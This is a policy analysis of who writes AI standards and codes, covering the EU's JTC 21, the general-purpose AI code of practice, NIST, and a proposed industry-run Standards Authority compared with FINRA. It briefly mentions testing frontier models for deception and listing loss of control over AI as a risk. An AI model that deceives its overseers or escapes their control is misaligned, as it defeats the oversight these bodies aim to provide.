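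CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify the members for *Bias baked in* (2025). It found 143 names by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles, then adding people whom others clearly described as members and a few more from conference pages and similar sources.

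| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together had 78 people, or 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, which usually had only one person each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each. Consultants' affiliations are harder to identify because they don't have to say which clients they represent.

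The list is incomplete, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership. It saw no reason to think that some kinds of member advertise their role more than others, but some probably do, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more to gain from mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn than a civil servant does.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people on the list were members, between 78 and 135 of the experts (39% to 68%) would have come from corporations and consultancies, depending on who the other 57 were. The Commission also acknowledged that industry still had a majority.

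In February 2026 the European Commission gave a different picture, citing a questionnaire launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21. Both counts might be roughly right. People may have joined in between, some members may not have answered the questionnaire, and a consultant whom the campaigners had grouped with industry could have answered as an independent. Outsiders can't check because the results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform. The Commission's figure also combines four groups, and a ministry official and a disability organisation may want different things.

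The national mirror committees matter more for the votes, and civil society is weaker there. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society supplied 4% of the members of France's AI committee and two of the 89 in Britain's. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described hearing very similar points from people from seven countries, then discovering that they "all have the same line manager".

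Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee has agreed on, so they can't simply vote for their employer's preference. But they have more time than most members to influence that position before the committee agrees on it.

The Commission defends industry's large role by saying that the work is highly technical and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both are true, but neither gives companies a special claim to decide how much bias a hiring tool may have.

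### Why so few groups take part

Most of the experts Galvagna interviewed thought the barriers to meaningful participation were prohibitive. They said the work took too much time, the procedures were complicated and opaque, and industry dominated the discussion. She spoke to only a few people, partly because the members' names were secret. At her workshop for civil society groups, few participants knew enough about AI standards to contribute with confidence, which is some evidence of the problem.

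Experience matters a lot in standards work. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents, while some colleagues had been writing standards for twenty years. Experts also usually pay for their own travel and hotels. A company can treat this as a cost of selling its products, but a charity has to find a donor to cover it.

Many of JTC 21's drafts also begin at the international bodies, ISO and the IEC, where Annex III organisations have no automatic right to take part. More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's list closely resembled ISO or IEC texts. Six of the seven international texts with a named editor had one from a corporation. A consumer expert who joins JTC 21 may therefore be commenting on choices that a company made several years earlier.

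The European Commission says EU money offsets most of what participation costs ANEC, ECOS and ETUC. It says it gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. Those sums cover all their work on standards, not only AI. Groups concerned with children, disability or racial discrimination have no Annex III place, but some take part by other routes, including the children's charity 5Rights, Equinet (a network of equality bodies) and the non-profit Algorithm Audit.

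Galvagna proposed widening the Annex III categories, giving more grants to individual experts and creating a central hub to support them. JTC 21 has no such hub, but it has an inclusiveness task group, which ETUC and SBS proposed and ETUC has chaired since it started work in January 2023. The group publishes a plain-language newsletter about the committee's work and ran the membership questionnaire. It has also proposed measures to make the work more inclusive, but these are on the same internal platform as the questionnaire's results.

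ANEC has tried a more direct remedy by setting up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, with money from the European AI & Society Fund. The experts began with two days of training in Brussels in April 2025. According to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, they would work at both national and European level. The national work makes sense because national bodies hold the votes. ANEC also planned a checklist to help civil society groups check draft standards against fundamental rights when they comment at the enquiry stage. Nine people can't attend every meeting, but they can cover eight countries where ANEC might otherwise have had nobody working on AI.

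Galvagna doubted that better representation would be enough. Questions such as how much bias is acceptable need a political and legal answer, and a rights expert on a technical committee has no more authority to give one than an engineer does. She suggested the Commission could write its own "common specifications" where the standards fell short. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, wanted stronger checks at the end of the process. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) called for a multidisciplinary Standardisation Scrutiny Board inside the Commission to help assess drafts. Either proposal would give more power to officials who are at least indirectly accountable to voters.

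### The fight over the meaning of risk

It is hard to find a clause in a European AI standard that civil society can be shown to have changed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing to EN 18286 "from the beginning" and with arguing for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability, but it doesn't identify any part of the standard that resulted from their work. The working documents are confidential, so outsiders can't compare ANEC's comments with successive drafts.

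More is known about a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Large US technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit. The disagreement delayed the start of the quality management work by more than a year. The members eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and depart from the rest.

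People who care about rights got much of what they wanted, but the published accounts don't show that civil society experts won the argument. The Commission's role is clearer. It concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, and it could have refused to give legal effect to any standard that copied the definition. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems. A campaigner with a limited budget might achieve more by persuading those officials than by attending every working group meeting.

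### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, so the complaint (1974/2025/MIK) was about the Commission's supervision of them. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee.

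The campaigners' legal argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The campaigners argued that if the standards are law, the public should be able to see who is writing them and how.

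The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment did not extend to drafts or minutes. It added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It said it had no record of the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, arguing that these require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, so companies that provide AI systems would have to leave.

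That last point is a good reason not to copy the expert-group rules in full, but it doesn't explain why CEN and CENELEC couldn't publish each expert's employer, which would exclude nobody. The Commission may also be right about the legal status of drafts, but its position means that the public gains a right to read a rule only after the debate about it has ended. The enquiry helps by letting outsiders comment on a draft before it becomes final, but they still don't learn who proposed the wording or what the group rejected.

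The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extended to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

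Anjinho closed the case on 25 November after finding no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their work properly and was trying to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions.

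The campaigners lost on the main question but gained some official support for one of their demands. The Commission doesn't have to follow the suggestions. Any new openness will also come too late for EN 18286, which had become applicable six weeks earlier, though JTC 21 still has other standards to finish.

### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The harmonised standards cover high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the AI Act provided for a code of practice, which could be ready sooner than the standards. The Act let the EU's AI Office invite model providers and national authorities to help draw up the code. Civil society, academics and other companies could "support the process".

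The AI Office interpreted this generously. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the office received 430 submissions in an initial consultation and that almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Thirteen independent experts chaired or vice-chaired four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of the most serious risks, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. The chairs included the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

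The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text themselves. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed on 10 July 2025. Participants could send written comments on each draft and attend online meetings with hundreds of other people. This process was easier to join and follow than JTC 21's. A small charity could read every draft for free and didn't need to know about mirror committees. But its experts could not sit in a small group and argue about a sentence until the group agreed on it.

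#### Separate meetings for model providers

Model providers had better access because they met the chairs and vice-chairs in dedicated workshops, which other stakeholders didn't attend. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in January 2025 that this would leave most of the work to large American companies. That spring, critics such as the German group LobbyControl pointed out that other stakeholders could do little more in the big online meetings than submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

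The chairs needed to talk to providers. Bengio and a fellow chair, Nuria Oliver, wrote that these companies would have to reduce "risks they are uniquely placed to address", and a safety test is useless if no developer can carry it out. The AI Office was also following the AI Act, which gives providers a larger role in the process than civil society. Companies may well have spoken more frankly about their testing without critics in the room. But the chairs could have held private sessions on trade secrets and security, and let a few civil society experts attend the rest.

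Providers had another advantage that no change to the meetings could have removed. Signing the code was voluntary, so a company that disliked a clause could threaten not to sign, and a code without signatories would have embarrassed the Commission. Meta did refuse to sign. Campaign groups had no comparable leverage. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process after the third draft because it thought the code did too little to protect people's access to reliable information, and the process continued without it.

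#### Discrimination leaves the list and partly returns

The changes to one provision show what participants could achieve without a vote. Under the AI Act, the most capable models can create "systemic" risks, including risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code had to specify which of these risks every signatory must assess.

The first draft listed six risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and large-scale discrimination. In December, discrimination was still on the compulsory list, but only if it was illegal. In March 2025, the third draft cut the list to four risks and moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies could consider if they thought them relevant.

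A serious argument for the cut was that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a crude hiring tool can discriminate just as badly. Other parts of the Act and existing equality law already deal with such tools. Civil society groups replied that a model used by thousands of companies can spread the same bias through all of them, and that the Act explicitly mentions fundamental rights. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act agreed, writing to the Commission that it was dangerous and undemocratic to make addressing these risks optional through a code.

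The final code was a compromise. It kept the compulsory list at four risks, but a signatory looking for other systemic risks now has to consider risks to fundamental rights, and the code gives discrimination as an example. The company itself then decides whether a risk is systemic. If it decides the risk isn't, the code's more demanding duties don't apply to that risk.

This is better evidence of influence than anything that has emerged from JTC 21, because anyone can compare the four texts. The final version moved towards what the campaigners had asked for. But they had powerful allies in members of Parliament, whom the Commission had more reason to worry about than charities. Their success was also limited to the search for risks, and a company that doesn't want to find discrimination can still conclude that there is too little of it to count.

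### Early drafts at NIST

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also takes advice without giving its advisers a vote. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes voluntary guidance. Before it published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, it held workshops, released drafts and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. In 2024 it set up a consortium on AI safety, in which companies, universities and civil society groups signed research agreements to work with its staff on testing and measurement. The more than 200 founding members included most of the leading AI developers.

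NIST keeps the final decision on its own documents, and its priorities can change with the government. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The people who had sent in comments could not block that instruction.

In 2025, NIST began a pilot project that lets civil society groups contribute to a standard before the first draft is written. For its "zero drafts", NIST collects ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, writes a preliminary text on a subject such as how to document a model or test an AI system, and offers it to a private standards body as a starting point. Contributors do not have to pay a membership fee or spend several years attending meetings. Once the standards body takes over, however, its members can rewrite the text, and a civil society group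 needs a seat there to defend what it contributed.

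## Would a standards body founded by AI companies share power?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027. It could decide how developers test their most capable models, which accidents they report and who audits them. The companies took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, but their plan omits the government supervision that limits FINRA's members. They have not said whether civil society will get any seats.

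### How the plan lost its government supervisor

Google made the first proposal in June 2026. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Walker (2026) wrote in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* that the FARO would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits.

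*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) calls the same body the Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO) and describes how it would work. A developer would certify itself to FARO before releasing a "significantly more capable" model. Established audit firms would review the developer once a year, and at first they would mainly check whether it had followed its own stated process. Such an audit can catch a company that skips its tests, but it doesn't check whether those tests are hard enough.

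The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, one of the bodies Google cites as a model, shares some power with customers. It writes reliability standards for the electric grid, and large and small electricity users have their own seats on the committee that elects its trustees. A FARO built the same way could give seats to hospitals, schools and consumer groups.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan under his own name. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". Developers would share those models with the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved effective,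 a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis's essay asks for a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* adds that he wants a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry and government. Neither account mentions a seat for civil society. The definition of "independent" also matters, because an open-source representative could work for Meta or Nvidia, which both publish models.

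Hassabis writes that technologists should not settle the economic and philosophical questions about AI alone, but he puts those questions after the technical ones. Some of them arise during testing. A benchmark can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. Austin quotes Sam Altman as saying that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Technical expertise, even a Turing Award winner's, doesn't qualify someone to decide how much harm people should accept.

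For a while the federal government seemed likely to set up the new body itself. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the proposal reached the White House chief of staff in July. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run both of the models Washington was considering by early September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly called President Trump about the proposed regulator.

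Stan reports that a draft executive order then stalled because too few people in the administration supported it. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* also attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight.

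### What the companies have disclosed

The companies tentatively call their organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and decide who is qualified to audit developers. It would also turn the voluntary promises developers have made into specific practices. 李 adds that the working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources to keep up.

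The people under discussion for the top positions include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. Beth Barnes, who founded the non-profit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, are possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached all of them, and some may no longer be under consideration. The companies have reportedly spoken to Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He left the White House in June and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

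None of these six people comes from a consumer group, a trade union or a civil rights organisation. Barnes, who runs a non-profit, is the closest to a civil society candidate, but a scientific adviser might not have a vote.

The companies have not said whether civil society will have seats on the board or, if so, how many, who would fill them and whether they would carry votes. They also have not explained who will pay for the authority or how it will punish a company that breaks its rules, and the membership is undecided. The authority would probably not assess Meta or many open-source developers at first, though it could later if their models became capable enough.

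These gaps may mean only that the founders haven't finished. If so, now is the easiest time to add public seats, because nobody has to give one up. Once a board exists, adding them will require its members to vote to reduce their own power.

### How FINRA limits its members

FINRA's member firms pay for it, but American law gives it much of its authority. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public must join, so a firm that dislikes a rule can't resign and carry on trading. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel members.

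The firms do not control the board, because FINRA's bylaws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. A public governor can't have significant business ties to a broker. Securities law also requires at least one board member to represent investors and the companies that issue securities. The SEC supervises the whole organisation. FINRA has to file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can stop them. Members can also appeal to the SEC against a penalty.

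| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Its members | Mostly industry | Not disclosed |
| Who must take part? | Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public | Nobody at first, then every developer releasing a frontier model in the United States | Undecided |
| Who has a majority on the board? | Public governors | Independent members | Not disclosed |
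| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The federal government | No government body |
| What happens to a company that fails? | A fine, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, its model stays off the US market | Not disclosed |
| Are there seats for the public? | Yes, but the board fills them | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The Standards Authority would therefore start without a government supervisor, and the companies have not promised a public majority or compulsory membership. The lack of a supervisor matters most because no government agency could block a change to the bylaws, as the SEC could if FINRA's board tried to give brokers a majority. The public might learn of such a change at the Standards Authority from the press.

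FINRA has many critics even with these safeguards. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has reasons to find fault, but it based its count on public records of complaints and regulatory actions.

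#### Why a public majority may not last

Even if a rule requires public members to outnumber industry members on a board, the members' views can change while they serve. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe a worry about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which the public members' conflicts of interest change and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

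Public members can easily lose control of a board if their majority is narrow. Suppose a board has 11 public members and 10 from industry, everyone votes, and 11 votes decide. If one public member regularly sides with industry, industry wins 11–10, even though the board still meets its quota of public members and no one has broken a rule.

Drift could be worse in AI than in finance because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. A professor might join the board with no ties to industry, then accept free computing power from a company for a laboratory or start considering a better-paid job there. Members can also drift without being offered anything, if they hear from company engineers every week and from affected communities once a year.

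Waiting periods between a board seat and a company job would help keep members independent of the companies, as would annual disclosure of grants and shareholdings. But if the board fills its own vacancies, as FINRA's does for public governors, members who have come to side with the companies can choose successors who agree with them. Outside groups that appointed their own members could replace one who sided with the companies, but they would be less likely to notice the change if the board kept its votes secret.

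### The case for starting without the government

The companies can point out that they asked for federal oversight first. The White House told them to agree among themselves, and it could take years to change its mind. At the G7 summit in June, before the White House gave that answer, Altman told heads of government, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, 2026).

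The government has also been an unreliable partner. Axios reports that in June it froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he used to work for Anthropic. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

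A shared standard could also ease Anthropic's worry that a developer who pauses alone will just fall behind careless rivals. If the main competitors have to run the same tests before release, each loses less by running them properly. And if the tests work, a future Congress could require them instead of designing its own.

These are good reasons to begin. Kahn reports that the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory and independent audits of whether companies met its standards. Hassabis's proposal included a move from voluntary to compulsory testing but gave no date for it. The Standards Authority can't make testing compulsory by itself, because only a government can keep a non-member's model off the market.

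Competitors have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He said the dispute was over who writes the rules, who takes part and whose interests the rules protect. Gomez has a commercial interest in the matter, and a seat for Cohere would not give patients or call-centre workers a seat. But three market leaders could write tests that only they can afford, and members with no products to sell would have less reason to agree to such tests.

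The arguments for starting without the White House don't justify excluding civil society. Reserving three board seats for civil society would take a few lines in a charter, and the founders are already searching for a chief executive. Without a government supervisor, the body would also need outsiders more than FINRA does, because nobody else could stop its members from going easy on themselves.

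### Who writes the standards under the White House Accord?

Five days after news of the Standards Authority broke, the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. In December the White House's AI task force, which the former SEC chair Jay Clayton leads, set the first deadlines. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists four commitments:

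| Deadline | What the companies must have in place |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Internal safety teams |
| 31 December 2026 | Partnerships with outside evaluators |
| 31 January 2027 | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Independent committees to review compliance |

According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies involved are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and minimum standards for the internal controls are due by the January deadline. The deadlines therefore also apply to companies that didn't found the Standards Authority, including Meta and Nvidia, which opposed new rules in the summer. LaCasse reports that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses the deadlines.

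It is also unclear who will write the minimum standards. The task force could write them, or the companies could, jointly or separately. The Standards Authority would be a natural choice if it opened in time, but the task force's announced deadlines do not include that role for it.

Who writes the standard will determine what the new auditors can find. Suppose a company writes a rule that its staff must spend two days looking for ways to make a new model help with a biological weapon. An auditor can confirm that they spent two days, and the company will pass even if a competent tester would need two weeks. Public health experts could argue for two weeks while the rule was being drafted, but after that they would be criticising a company that had met the standard.

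Companies that hire their own auditors may also prefer lenient ones. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Anthropic's own policy proposals include assigning assessors at random. That would stop a company from choosing its own assessor, but the assessor would still have to apply whatever standard it was given.

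The compliance committees could give outsiders a role, because the companies have promised that the committees will be independent. But a retired executive from another technology company might count as independent just because they don't work for the developer. A company could go further, without the task force's permission, by asking a consumer organisation or a union to appoint one of the members.

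### Who drafted the Dumfries House Principles?

The most recent set of shared rules is the Dumfries House Principles. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises private conferences, then ran further discussions, and the principles were released at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

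The ten principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, caution with frontier AI, and a fair division of benefits and burdens. They also call for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). They set no tests, deadlines or penalties, and the foundation says they aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

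Companies clearly helped draft the principles. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. It also mentions "leading voices" from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy, but in a sentence about who was coming to the palace reception. It names no civil society organisation, and it is unclear whether these people helped write the principles or only attended the reception.

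The discussions were confidential, so outsiders can't check who proposed what. The King said there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", which may well be true, and privacy may have helped competitors to speak frankly. But confidentiality also prevents a charity that took part from showing its supporters what it changed, and leaves charities that stayed away unable to tell whether they missed anything. Publishing the list of contributors would fix part of this without revealing what was discussed.

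The secrecy does limited harm because the principles are so general. If the Standards Authority or a government later uses them as the starting point for detailed rules, who took part in the discussions will matter more.

### Reserved seats, neutral money and enforcement

The most detailed alternative comes from Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Two of them are former government AI officials: Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They think a body like FINRA could work if its designers separated three jobs that the companies' plans tend to combine.

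Only money from outside the industry should fund the writing of the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public would then evaluate the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing the research organisation RAND, which can handle classified work, with a group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, which has expertise in civil rights.

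This would address the cause of drift. An organisation that writes specifications with a foundation's or a government's money can tighten a test without worrying that a developer will cut its budget. Hassabis argues that the money must come mostly from industry because talent and large-scale testing are expensive. But writing the specifications is probably the cheapest of the three jobs, since most of the computing power goes on running the tests. His argument therefore applies least to writing specifications, the job for which neutral money matters most.

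The same proposal would reserve board seats for public interest organisations and allied governments, and protect a budget for assessing effects on rights such as privacy. It justifies this on practical grounds, because foreign governments and the public are unlikely to trust a certificate from an organisation that excludes them. It would also tie each company's funding to several years of guaranteed access to its models, including those it uses only internally. Public members couldn't do much with their seats if a developer could withdraw a model whenever it expected a bad result.

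The proposal doesn't specify how many seats to reserve, who would choose the members or whether they could block anything. Two public interest members on a board of fifteen would satisfy it, and the other thirteen could outvote them. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives environmental and social groups far more weight than that.

Brookings concentrates on enforcement. It accepts the companies' idea of an international standards process but wants industry and civil society to write the standards together. Governments would oversee the work and make the standards enforceable. The standards would also cover how companies behave in the market, including whether they give smaller developers fair access to models and computing power. Brookings discloses at the end of its article that Google and Meta are donors.

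Its example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. Countries that ignore the task force's standards risk being blacklisted, which deters banks. The standards are therefore enforced, but that doesn't guarantee that civil society benefits. Some governments used the task force's rule on terrorist financing through charities as an excuse to restrict charities they disliked, and non-profit groups spent years getting the rule narrowed. Those groups would have done better if they had had a say in the original text.

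*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes writing civil society representation into federal law. This would be the most secure option, since the founders of a private body couldn't later vote to remove it. It is also the slowest, and the companies may have a working organisation, with its own staff and established practices, long before Congress passes a law.

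### What happened at the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies have founded a body with civil society members before. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice and encourage discussion. They promised to share its leadership equally with people from outside the companies, and the early board included a director from the American Civil Liberties Union. Non-profit organisations eventually made up more than half of its members. Formally, this arrangement offered civil society more than the Standards Authority's founders have.

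Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance. Some of the partnership's members sold such technology, so the members were unlikely to agree on a ban.

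Other groups found the partnership useful enough to stay. It has published practical guidance, including a 2023 framework on AI-generated media supported by OpenAI, TikTok and Witness, a human rights organisation that works with video. Access Now's letter describes one member's experience. A group that campaigns for bans may get less from a forum built on agreement than a group that wants better labels on synthetic videos.

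An equal share of the partnership's board gave little power, because the board could publish recommendations but couldn't make Amazon or Google follow them. The Standards Authority could have the opposite problem, with rules that matter but no public members to vote on them. An advocacy group that receives an invitation should ask what the board can make its founders do, and whether the founders can change those powers without the group's consent. Access Now was able to leave the partnership and say why, but a group that accepts a seat under a strict confidentiality agreement might not be able to explain its departure.

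## What happened when other fields gave outsiders a vote?

Civil society has had few votes in decisions about AI, so most of the evidence on what votes achieve comes from other fields. German employees elect company directors, environmental groups hold a third of the votes in a timber certification scheme, human rights groups share a board with internet companies, and AIDS activists won votes on the committees that planned American drug trials. These groups differed widely in formal power. They also differed in how much the other side needed their cooperation, which often mattered more.

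### German worker directors

Large German companies have two boards. The executive board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints and monitors the executives, can dismiss them, and often has to approve the biggest investments. By law, employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 workers and half in those with more than 2,000.

Even with half the seats on a German company's board, workers can't block a decision. If a vote is tied, the chair, who normally represents the shareholders, can vote a second time. On a board of 20, ten shareholder representatives who vote together can therefore pass anything. Göres (2026), in *50 Jahre Mitbestimmungsgesetz*, recalls that the German trade union federation opposed the 1976 law that created these boards for this reason. The employers' federation also opposed it, warning that it would restrict the freedom of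 business.

Worker directors see the board papers and can question executives. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) reports that supervisory boards often vote unanimously. This could mean worker directors persuade the others before the vote, or give in when they know they will lose.

Simple comparisons of companies with and without worker directors can mislead. The economist Christine Blandhol and her co-authors found that Norwegian employees earned more at companies with worker directors, but mainly because those companies were larger and more unionised. The same problem could affect some of the studies in *Mitbestimmung*, where the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung reports that companies with worker directors often perform better.

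#### A natural experiment from 1994

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining used a change in German law to make a fairer comparison. Until 1994, almost every stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. A last-minute compromise in parliament then abolished this rule for corporations with up to 500 employees that were incorporated on or after 10 August 1994. Older corporations had to keep their worker directors permanently. Two similar companies incorporated a few months apart could therefore have different boards.

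The researchers compared corporations founded in the two years before the change with those founded in the two years after it. They then made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to remove any difference that came only from being slightly older:

*effect = (older corporations − younger corporations) − (older limited companies − younger limited companies)*.

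The law did change the makeup of the boards. Among small listed corporations, workers held 29.9% of the seats in those founded before 1994 and 3% in those founded afterwards.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of one-third worker representation | How certain is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, allowing for differences between workers | 0.4% to 2.3% higher | The main comparison rules out an increase of more than about 4% |
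| Buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker | Roughly 55% to 80% higher | Very imprecise, and the true effect could be much smaller |
| Value added per worker | 2% to 8% higher | Too imprecise to rule out no effect or a fall |
| Profits | No detectable effect | The data did not include dividends |
| Survival of the company | No detectable effect | About half of the companies still existed after 20 years, with or without worker directors |

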